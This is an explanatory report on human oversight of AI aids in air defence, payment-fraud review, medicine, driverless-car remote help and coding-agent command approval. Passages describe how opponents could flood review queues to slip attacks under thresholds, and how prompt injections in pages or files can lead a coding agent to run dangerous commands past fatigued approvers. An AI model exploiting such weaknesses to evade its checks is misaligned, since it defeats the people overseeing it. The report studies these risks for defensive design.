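A second source helps if it can be right when the first is wrong. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 online participants advice from one, three or five AIs, each 70% accurate. Participants predicted incomes, reoffending and speed-dating outcomes, and faced no opponent. They were more accurate with a small panel than with a single AI, but larger panels didn't improve accuracy further. When the AIs agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people.

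The value of agreement among AIs depends on where their advice comes from. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated errors, a unanimous answer to a yes-or-no question is right 93% of the time, but only 70% of the time if all three copy the same source. An operator who sees three matching answers cannot tell which case applies without knowing what data each AI used.

A different kind of evidence is usually more useful than another model. The crew of the *Vincennes* could have read the altitude on their consoles in a few seconds. If an opponent can fool each of two unrelated sensors 40% of the time, it can fool both at once only 16% of the time. But if the crew may act only when both sensors agree, the opponent can stop the defence by jamming either one. The team has to decide beforehand what to do when the sources conflict.

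### Planted threats and failing software

Managers can slip fake threats into an operator's normal work, as the researchers did with mammograms, and count how many the operator misses. They get a result within minutes, whereas the outcome of a real case may take months to emerge.

Suppose a security operations centre receives 1,000 alerts a day and one real attack every ten days. Planting two fake attacks a day, at 15 minutes each, takes half an hour of analysts' time. After 50 days, the centre has 100 results. If analysts missed 30 of the fake attacks, the true miss rate is probably between 21% and 39%.

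The fake threats do little to keep analysts alert, because threats still make up only about 0.2% of alerts. Raising that to 2% would take about 20 fakes a day and five hours of work, and luggage searchers still missed nearly half of the targets at that rate. Short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked in the laboratory and would take less time.

Planting fake threats can also be dangerous, because analysts may come to assume that the next threat is a test. With two fakes a day, they would be right about 95% of the time, and an opponent who knows about the programme can make an attack resemble a test. Analysts therefore need to respond fully to every threat and learn only afterwards whether it was a test. At a weapon console, the software must also make it impossible to fire on a fake. Alves and colleagues suggest a gentler version, in which managers periodically give each analyst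 randomly chosen cases to measure how well the analyst performs.

A drill can test the whole team by making the AI fail. The instructor might corrupt the AI's labels for 20 minutes and measure how long the crew takes to notice and what it does next. This takes up each person's training time but adds no time to a real decision. The evidence that it helps is indirect. Pilots in the cockpit experiment learned to recognise false terrain warnings, but many then switched the system off. A good drill would also teach people how to keep using the parts they can still trust. It cannot prepare them for a kind of attack the instructor has not thought of.

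### Help that varies with the workload

An AI aid can do more when the operator is busy and less when things are quiet. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulated this for Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system. Banks can hold a suspicious transfer for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. If no analyst decides in time, the payment goes through and the bank cannot reverse it.

The researchers compared two rules. The fixed rule always sent transfers above a certain score to analysts and blocked the highest-scoring ones automatically. The queue-aware rule blocked nothing automatically, but it sent fewer transfers to analysts as their queue grew. The averages over ten simulated runs were:

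| Analysts | Held transfers that nobody reviewed: fixed rule | Queue-aware rule | Victims' money lost: fixed rule | Queue-aware rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 1% | 13% | 22% |
| 5 | 19% | 1% | 18% | 22% |
| 4 | 59% | 3% | 29% | 24% |
| 3 | 77% | 12% | 34% | 32% |

With no intervention, 78% of the money was lost. The fixed rule did better than the queue-aware rule with a full team, but lost its advantage as the team shrank. The queue-aware rule's lead with four analysts did not hold up in ten further runs. Because only the fixed rule included automatic blocks, the comparison does not isolate the effect of adapting to the workload.

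Matching analysts' shifts to the hours when transfers arrive made a larger difference. Under the fixed rule, with six analysts and the same total hours, it cut the share of held transfers that nobody reviewed from 52% to 2%. Managers could do this before buying adaptive software.

Changing the mode takes up the operator's time in a way that adjusting a threshold does not, because the operator has to notice the change and remember what the software is now doing. A misunderstanding about Patriot's mode contributed to the loss of an F/A-18. The simulated fraudsters did not respond to either rule, but a real opponent could flood the queue to raise the threshold, then send an attack that falls just below it. Reserving some review time that the queue cannot use up would make this tactic less reliable.

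### When waiting for a person loses

All of these designs need someone with time to respond. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that waiting for that person makes the defender lose against some opponents. AI can gather and interpret evidence almost instantly, but people still take time to decide, and an opponent who lets machines attack without approval avoids that delay. The article also questions what the reviewer contributes, since repeating the AI's work uses up most of the time the AI saved, while not repeating it defeats much of the purpose of review. It applies the argument mainly to computer networks and does not recommend rushing to full autonomy in lethal decisions.

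The argument holds for the fastest attacks, such as the network intrusion that spread in 27 seconds. It is less convincing for software flaws, which the article also discusses, because organisations typically take months to fix them and half an hour of human review adds little to that delay.

Mistakes are also less harmful to attackers than to defenders. An attacking program that breaks into the wrong computer loses a little time, while a defending program that disconnects the wrong computer harms the people it is meant to protect. A defender therefore has to weigh the attacks that faster action would stop against the mistakes that review would prevent.

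Suppose that waiting for review lets 30% of attacks succeed that immediate action would have stopped, and that reviewers would prevent 80% of mistaken actions. For every 100 flags:

| Action | Real threats | Extra attacks stopped by acting at once | Extra mistakes | Acting at once is better if a successful attack does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a laptop | 20 | 6 | 64 | over 11 times the harm of a mistake |
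| Fire at an aircraft in mixed traffic | 9 | 2.7 | 73 | over 27 times the harm of a mistake |
| Fire at an apparent ballistic missile | 99 | 30 | 0.8 | over 3% of the harm of a mistake |

An intrusion can easily cost 11 times as much as disconnecting a laptop, so the software should usually act at once. Very few attacks would justify shooting down 27 harmless aircraft. Acting at once is clearly better for ballistic missiles, as long as nearly all the flags are real. These figures assume that reviewers never dismiss a real attack, so they somewhat understate the case for automatic action.

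### Limits, reversal and an early halt

People can keep some control over fast systems by setting limits in advance. Pix, for example, does not let individuals send more than 1,000 reais between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m. unless they have raised the limit themselves. This restricts how much a thief can steal even if the software detects nothing suspicious, and it takes no time to apply.

An opponent who knows the limit will stay just below it and repeat the theft elsewhere, so a defender also needs a limit on the total. An hourly cap on withdrawals might have reduced the losses at Binance, but only if the thieves could not also change the cap.

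Within the limits, software should prefer actions that people can undo. A bank can release a held payment, but Brazilian banks returned only 9% of the disputed money they accepted as stolen in 2025. Even minor harms add up if the software acts often enough. With the least accurate scoring model in the Pix simulation, automatic blocking refused about 423,000 legitimate payments. The combined cost of fraud and refused payments was nearly eight times the amount at risk from fraud, so blocking nothing would have cost less.

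Finally, any team member should be able to halt the automatic action early, without first persuading a superior that something is wrong. The evidence for this comes from accidents, such as the slow response aboard *Gettysburg* to calls to stop shooting. If software is allowed to disconnect 20 laptops an hour at an even pace, halting it after six minutes limits the damage to two laptops. Because an opponent could try to provoke needless halts, each halt should cover one function and expire after a few minutes unless somebody renews it.

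This answer works well for laptops, suspicious emails and held payments. It fails for actions that nobody can undo and that finish before anyone can object, such as firing a missile at an aircraft a few miles away or sending a large payment that settles in seconds. For those actions, the only protection is the limits set in advance, which are adequate only if they describe situations in which almost every flag is correct. A ballistic missile's path may meet that standard, although a false track of this kind led to the F/A-18 loss.

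An attack on a building is just as irreversible, but the staff usually has hours or days to check the target, so a faster opponent is rarely a good reason to skip review. The hardest case is an unidentified aircraft approaching a ship when the crew has a minute left to decide. Automatic fire would kill too many innocent people, but the crew could lose the ship if it waits for certainty. None of these designs removes that choice, so the crew's most useful work comes earlier, when it can still repair its identification equipment and find out which friendly aircraft are in the air.

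## What carries over to medicine, transport and the supervision of AI agents

Most people who share decisions with AI work in places such as hospitals, transport companies and software firms, where an opponent is rare or absent. A lesson from air defence applies there if the conditions it depends on are also present. Six conditions matter most: the time available, the base rate, the speed and accuracy of feedback, the presence of an opponent, whether people can undo the action, and staffing.

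Whether a lesson carries over depends on why it holds. Waits become long even before an operator is fully busy, because cases arrive irregularly and each one takes time. This happens with or without an opponent, so the lesson applies wherever people work through a queue. An opponent who spaces out attacks can do more damage than one who clusters them, because the operator's trust recovers in between. That lesson has no use where nobody chooses when the errors happen.

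| Condition | Air defence | Medical diagnosis | Remote help for driverless cars | Approving a coding agent's commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Seconds or minutes | Usually minutes or days | Seconds | No fixed limit, but the agent waits |
| Base rate | Very few contacts are hostile | Low in screening, higher among referred patients | Most requests are routine | Most commands are harmless |
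| Feedback | Often late, and an enemy can falsify it | Often late, but rarely falsified | Usually quick | Quick for a crash, slow for a leak |
| Opponent | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Can people undo it? | Not a launch | Many treatments, but not every delay | A stop, but not a collision | Most edits, but not a leak |
| Staffing | A crew for one area | Often one doctor for each case | One person for dozens of cars | One developer, sometimes with several agents |

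The test works only if researchers know why a result occurs. For example, nobody is sure whether accuracy falls during a long watch because people are exhausted or because they are bored, so it is hard to predict whether accuracy would fall in a busy ambulance, and researchers would have to measure it there.

### Doctors and wrong advice

Overreliance can occur without an opponent. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer to each question with the sources it cited. The doctors judged whether each source supported the AI's answer, and could then change their own answer. The experiment did not vary time pressure or workload.

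The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The paper's counts imply that the AI was right in 87.5% of these decisions, so the doctors gained a lot from it but did worse than it would have done alone. Many human-AI pairs in earlier experiments also did worse than the AI alone.

What the doctors thought of the sources made a large difference:

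| The doctor's view of the sources | Doctor wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | Doctor right, AI wrong: kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the AI | 77% of 121 cases | 35% of 23 cases |
| None supported the AI | 34% of 50 cases | 92% of 25 cases |

Relying on the sources was sensible on average. When most of the doctors rating a question thought a source supported the AI's answer, the answer was right 93% of the time, and 66% otherwise. But doctors who had been right usually switched to the AI's wrong answer when a source seemed to support it. The figures for wrong advice come from 48 cases, and the researchers did not assign convincing sources at random. Doctors who were already wavering may have judged the sources more generously, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference.

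This result is also a warning for intelligence staff, because an opponent can deliberately supply them with a misleading source, whereas in a clinic one turns up by accident.

Explanations don't reliably protect against bad AI advice in medicine either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not prevent this.

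### What happens when the AI is switched off

People who stop practising a skill may lose it, as Hawley and colleagues warned about air defence crews. The most direct medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths that can become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study that measured the loss directly. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to point out possible growths. In colonoscopies they did without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of patients in the three months after.

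The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or season could explain some of the fall. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over years. The doctors may have been less attentive without the AI's prompts, rather than less able, and practice would do little to fix that.

AI can also help these doctors while it is on. In a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found growths in 59.1% of patients when they used AI and 46.6% when they did not. The gain was significant for experts but not for less experienced doctors. However, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* cites more recent studies of ordinary practice that cast doubt on this benefit.

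If both effects are real and apply to the same doctors, AI adds 12.5 percentage points when it is on, and the loss of skill subtracts 6 when it is off. A clinic then gains overall if it uses AI in more than about a third of its colonoscopies, since 6 ÷ (6 + 12.5) is 32%. (Treating the two effects as proportional changes raises this threshold to 44%.) Most clinics that buy the software could easily exceed either figure. An air defence crew cannot count on doing so, because an opponent can try to disable its software just before an attack. The same loss of skill is therefore more dangerous for the crew.

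### Ambulance crews

Ambulance crews work with little time, divided attention and unreliable reports. In *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American emergency clinicians about the technology they use and the AI they might have in future. Nineteen described information getting distorted between the caller, the dispatcher and the crew. One had arrived at calls for abdominal pain and found patients in cardiac arrest.

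Nineteen also worried about AI's accuracy, 15 about disruption to their work, and nine about over-reliance and loss of skill. The concern about disruption is reasonable, because 16 of the 18 devices and programs that Hou and colleagues list require both eyes and hands. An AI that put its advice on another screen would take time away from looking at the patient.

Hou and colleagues therefore recommend that AI make no requests of the crew during the most urgent calls, such as a cardiac arrest. It could collect data in the background during those calls and offer suggestions on calmer ones. When it needs to communicate, it could use sound. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives this idea some support. In its experiment, touch signals improved the awareness of people monitoring driverless ground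 and air vehicles without adding to their workload, though participants rated their own awareness and workload.

The interviews are good evidence about where AI would get in the way, but they cannot show whether it would help patients, because the clinicians were discussing imaginary systems. Nobody has tested the recommendation. Keeping the AI silent during urgent calls is also risky, because that is when a wrong drug dose does the most harm. A crew that wants no other advice might still accept a single loud warning about a dose ten times too high.

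The clinicians said that under stress they fall back to the level of their training. Hou and colleagues cite a simulated cardiac emergency in which highly stressed paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their communication, recall and overall performance got worse. Rehearsed routines seem to help ambulance crews, yet Army investigators blamed "rote drills" for some of the Patriot crews' mistakes. The difference is that a heart attack does not change in response to the treatment protocol, while Patriot crews had to recognise when the software's label was wrong, which their drills had not prepared them to do.

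### Why hospitals need not deter tumours

Random review can deter an opponent who fears being caught. Radiologists looking for tumours face no such opponent, so reviewing scans at random to deter one would waste their time.

Suppose an AI clears 10,000 scans but misses a cancer in 20 of them. Radiologists have time to reread 1,250 of the scans, and they recognise 80% of the missed cancers they see. If they choose scans at random, those scans will contain 2.5 of the missed cancers on average, and the radiologists will find two. If they reread the scans the AI was least sure about, and those include 12 of the missed cancers, they will find nine or ten.

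A fixed rule is safe here because cancers, unlike an opponent, cannot learn it and avoid it.

A few random checks are still worth making, because the AI may be confidently wrong about some kinds of cancer or may get worse when the hospital buys a new scanner. But they are slow, because at these rates radiologists would have to reread about 625 random scans for each cancer they found. The hospital's insurer, by contrast, has good reason to keep checking claims at random, because some people file false claims on purpose.

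### One person and 43 driverless cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses remote staff to help its cars in situations the software can't resolve alone. The person gives advice and the software makes the final decision, which reverses the usual roles. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They respond to requests from the cars and do not watch them continuously.

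Under the neglect-time formula, one person can serve 43 cars only if each car can drive without help for at least 42 times as long as it takes to help it. If each answer takes 30 seconds, each car must go at least 21 minutes between questions, and longer if no car is to wait for an answer. Outsiders cannot check whether Waymo meets this condition. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven driverless-vehicle companies it covered refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in.

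Sometimes many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark over a large area. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sometimes asked for confirmation first, and so many asked at once that a backlog formed. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled and that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

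If 70 agents are on duty and 1,500 cars request help in the same minute, with each answer taking 30 seconds, the last car will wait nearly 11 minutes, even if no other car needs help. It may then drive to the next dark junction and ask again. The effect is the same as that of deliberate saturation, and the average request rate on ordinary days would not have predicted it. The report from Markey's office gives much attention to signal delays, which mostly averaged between a tenth and a third of a second, but the queue mattered far more in the blackout.

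Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was small. It is now giving the cars information about power cuts so that they ask less often. This will shorten the queue but give people fewer chances to correct the cars. Whether the change makes the cars safer depends on how often the human agents' answers prevented a mistake, and Waymo has not published that figure.

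Remote staff can also give a car the wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the American transport safety board, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus picking up children in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. There was no crash, and the board has not yet determined the cause.

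The car was acting correctly until it followed a person's dangerous advice. A security analyst can likewise overrule software that is right, by dismissing a real attack it has flagged. All seven companies told Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but this car did not.

A better rule for such questions would depend on whether a mistake can be undone. A car that waits needlessly behind a bus loses a minute, but one that passes wrongly could kill a child. One agent's "yes" should therefore be enough to keep the car waiting, while a "no" should need support from a second person or the car's own cameras. These extra checks would lengthen the queue, so Waymo could use the rule only for a few dangerous situations.

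### Taking back control

Some cars drive themselves until they meet a situation they cannot handle, then signal the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles about how long drivers take to respond. It defines takeover time as the time from the signal to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. One earlier analysis of 520 cases found an average of 2.7 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.7 to 19.8 seconds.

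An average is a poor guide to how much warning a driver needs, because a minority of drivers take far longer than the rest. In one experiment, young drivers who were talking on the phone in dense traffic took 3.7 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2. If their times follow a typical skewed distribution (a lognormal one), the results of different warnings would be:

| Warning | Drivers who have not yet acted when it ends |
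|---|---|
| 3.7 seconds | 43% |
| 5 seconds | 13% |
| 7 seconds | under 2% |

The measure stops at the driver's first movement, so a driver who acts in time may still not understand what is happening. Earlier warnings generally lead to better driving, but only up to a point. Liang and colleagues report that people may treat a very early warning as a false alarm. They favour a warning that varies with the driver and the traffic, but say this needs more research.

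Pilots and air defence crews have different training and tasks, so the response times in seconds do not carry over to them. They probably also have a long tail of slow responses, because any operator may be looking elsewhere when the request comes. A designer who gives a missile crew 20 seconds to veto an engagement should measure how long the slowest crews take to understand it and stop it, because a crew that averages 15 seconds could still miss the deadline often.

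### Approving an agent's commands

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a computer. If it asks permission before each command, its user is in much the same position as the officer who must authorise a launch. Most requests are harmless, and a user may get hundreds in a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

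Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its agent approve 97% of permission requests. That alone doesn't show carelessness, since a careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which the researchers replaced the text of one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

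Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of this drop is probably due to fatigue, but testers who click without reading also get through more requests, so the people who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start.

The experiment probably makes people look worse than they are. The testers had no opponent and worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not harm anything they cared about. Even so, developers would have to be several times more careful with their own files than the testers were to match the automated check.

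The results also show that a second check adds little when both checks tend to miss the same things. The automated check missed 116 commands, and testers caught six of those. If the errors had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16. Together, the two checks would have caught 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the automated check alone.

In August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default for many customers. It lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones, so the user moves from approving actions to supervisory control. A rule that demands constant approval can end with no check at all, because users may turn off the requests. About 62% of users had already switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about a common type of command, which is more dangerous than using the automated check. Pilots in the cockpit experiment did much the same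 with false collision alerts.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Business customers who adopted the automated check completed about 25% more code changes. Neither comparison was randomised, so developers who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, and those who switched may already have been keener users.

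These are Anthropic's figures for its own product. In its engineering article, Anthropic also reports that the check wrongly blocked only about 0.4% of harmless actions in real use. The 89% would mean little without a low rate of wrongful blocks, because a check that blocked everything would catch 100% of dangerous commands.

People do seem to examine some requests, since users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits before starting work. They may reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous, so this doesn't prove that they would notice a threat. Still, one plan is easier to think about than 50 commands. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions at once with the automated check and reviews individual actions only when the work affects other teams. This is a sensible way to defer to the check, because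 it saves the engineer's time for mistakes that would harm others. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

An opponent may be present here as well, because agents read web pages, emails and files that can contain prompt injections. The user typically sees the agent's command but not the text that led to it, just as the officials who nearly had the Chinese ship boarded saw a report but not where it came from. Showing the user the source of an unusual command would give them some independent evidence. Random review would do little to deter this kind of attack, since an attacker who plants text on a public page risks almost nothing if someone finds it. Limits that the user sets in advance, such as keeping the agent away from passwords and customer records, protect better because they work even when nobody is watching.

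### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act turns several of these lessons into legal duties. *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in law enforcement, hiring and some medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. Oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use.

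The article also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, which it defines as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output. Awareness alone is probably a weak protection. In the phishing trial, analysts knew that some of the agent's verdicts were wrong, but 46% still missed an attack that it had cleared. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias.

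That criticism is persuasive for busy workplaces, because Article 14 sets no limit on how many cases one person may oversee and no minimum time for each. A hospital could buy a well-designed system and then give its staff ten seconds per scan. The requirement to suit oversight to its context might rule this out, but only if regulators and courts interpret it that way.

Under a more specific rule for identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, border and asylum work can be exempt where the law treats the requirement as disproportionate. The Minab strike suggests that a second confirmation adds little if both people rely on the same evidence.

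None of these duties applies yet. According to National Law Review, they were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, which quotes the clause, warns that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. An air defence system is clearly excluded. Software that both an army and a police force use to identify people would not be used exclusively for defence, so the police could not rely on the army's exemption.
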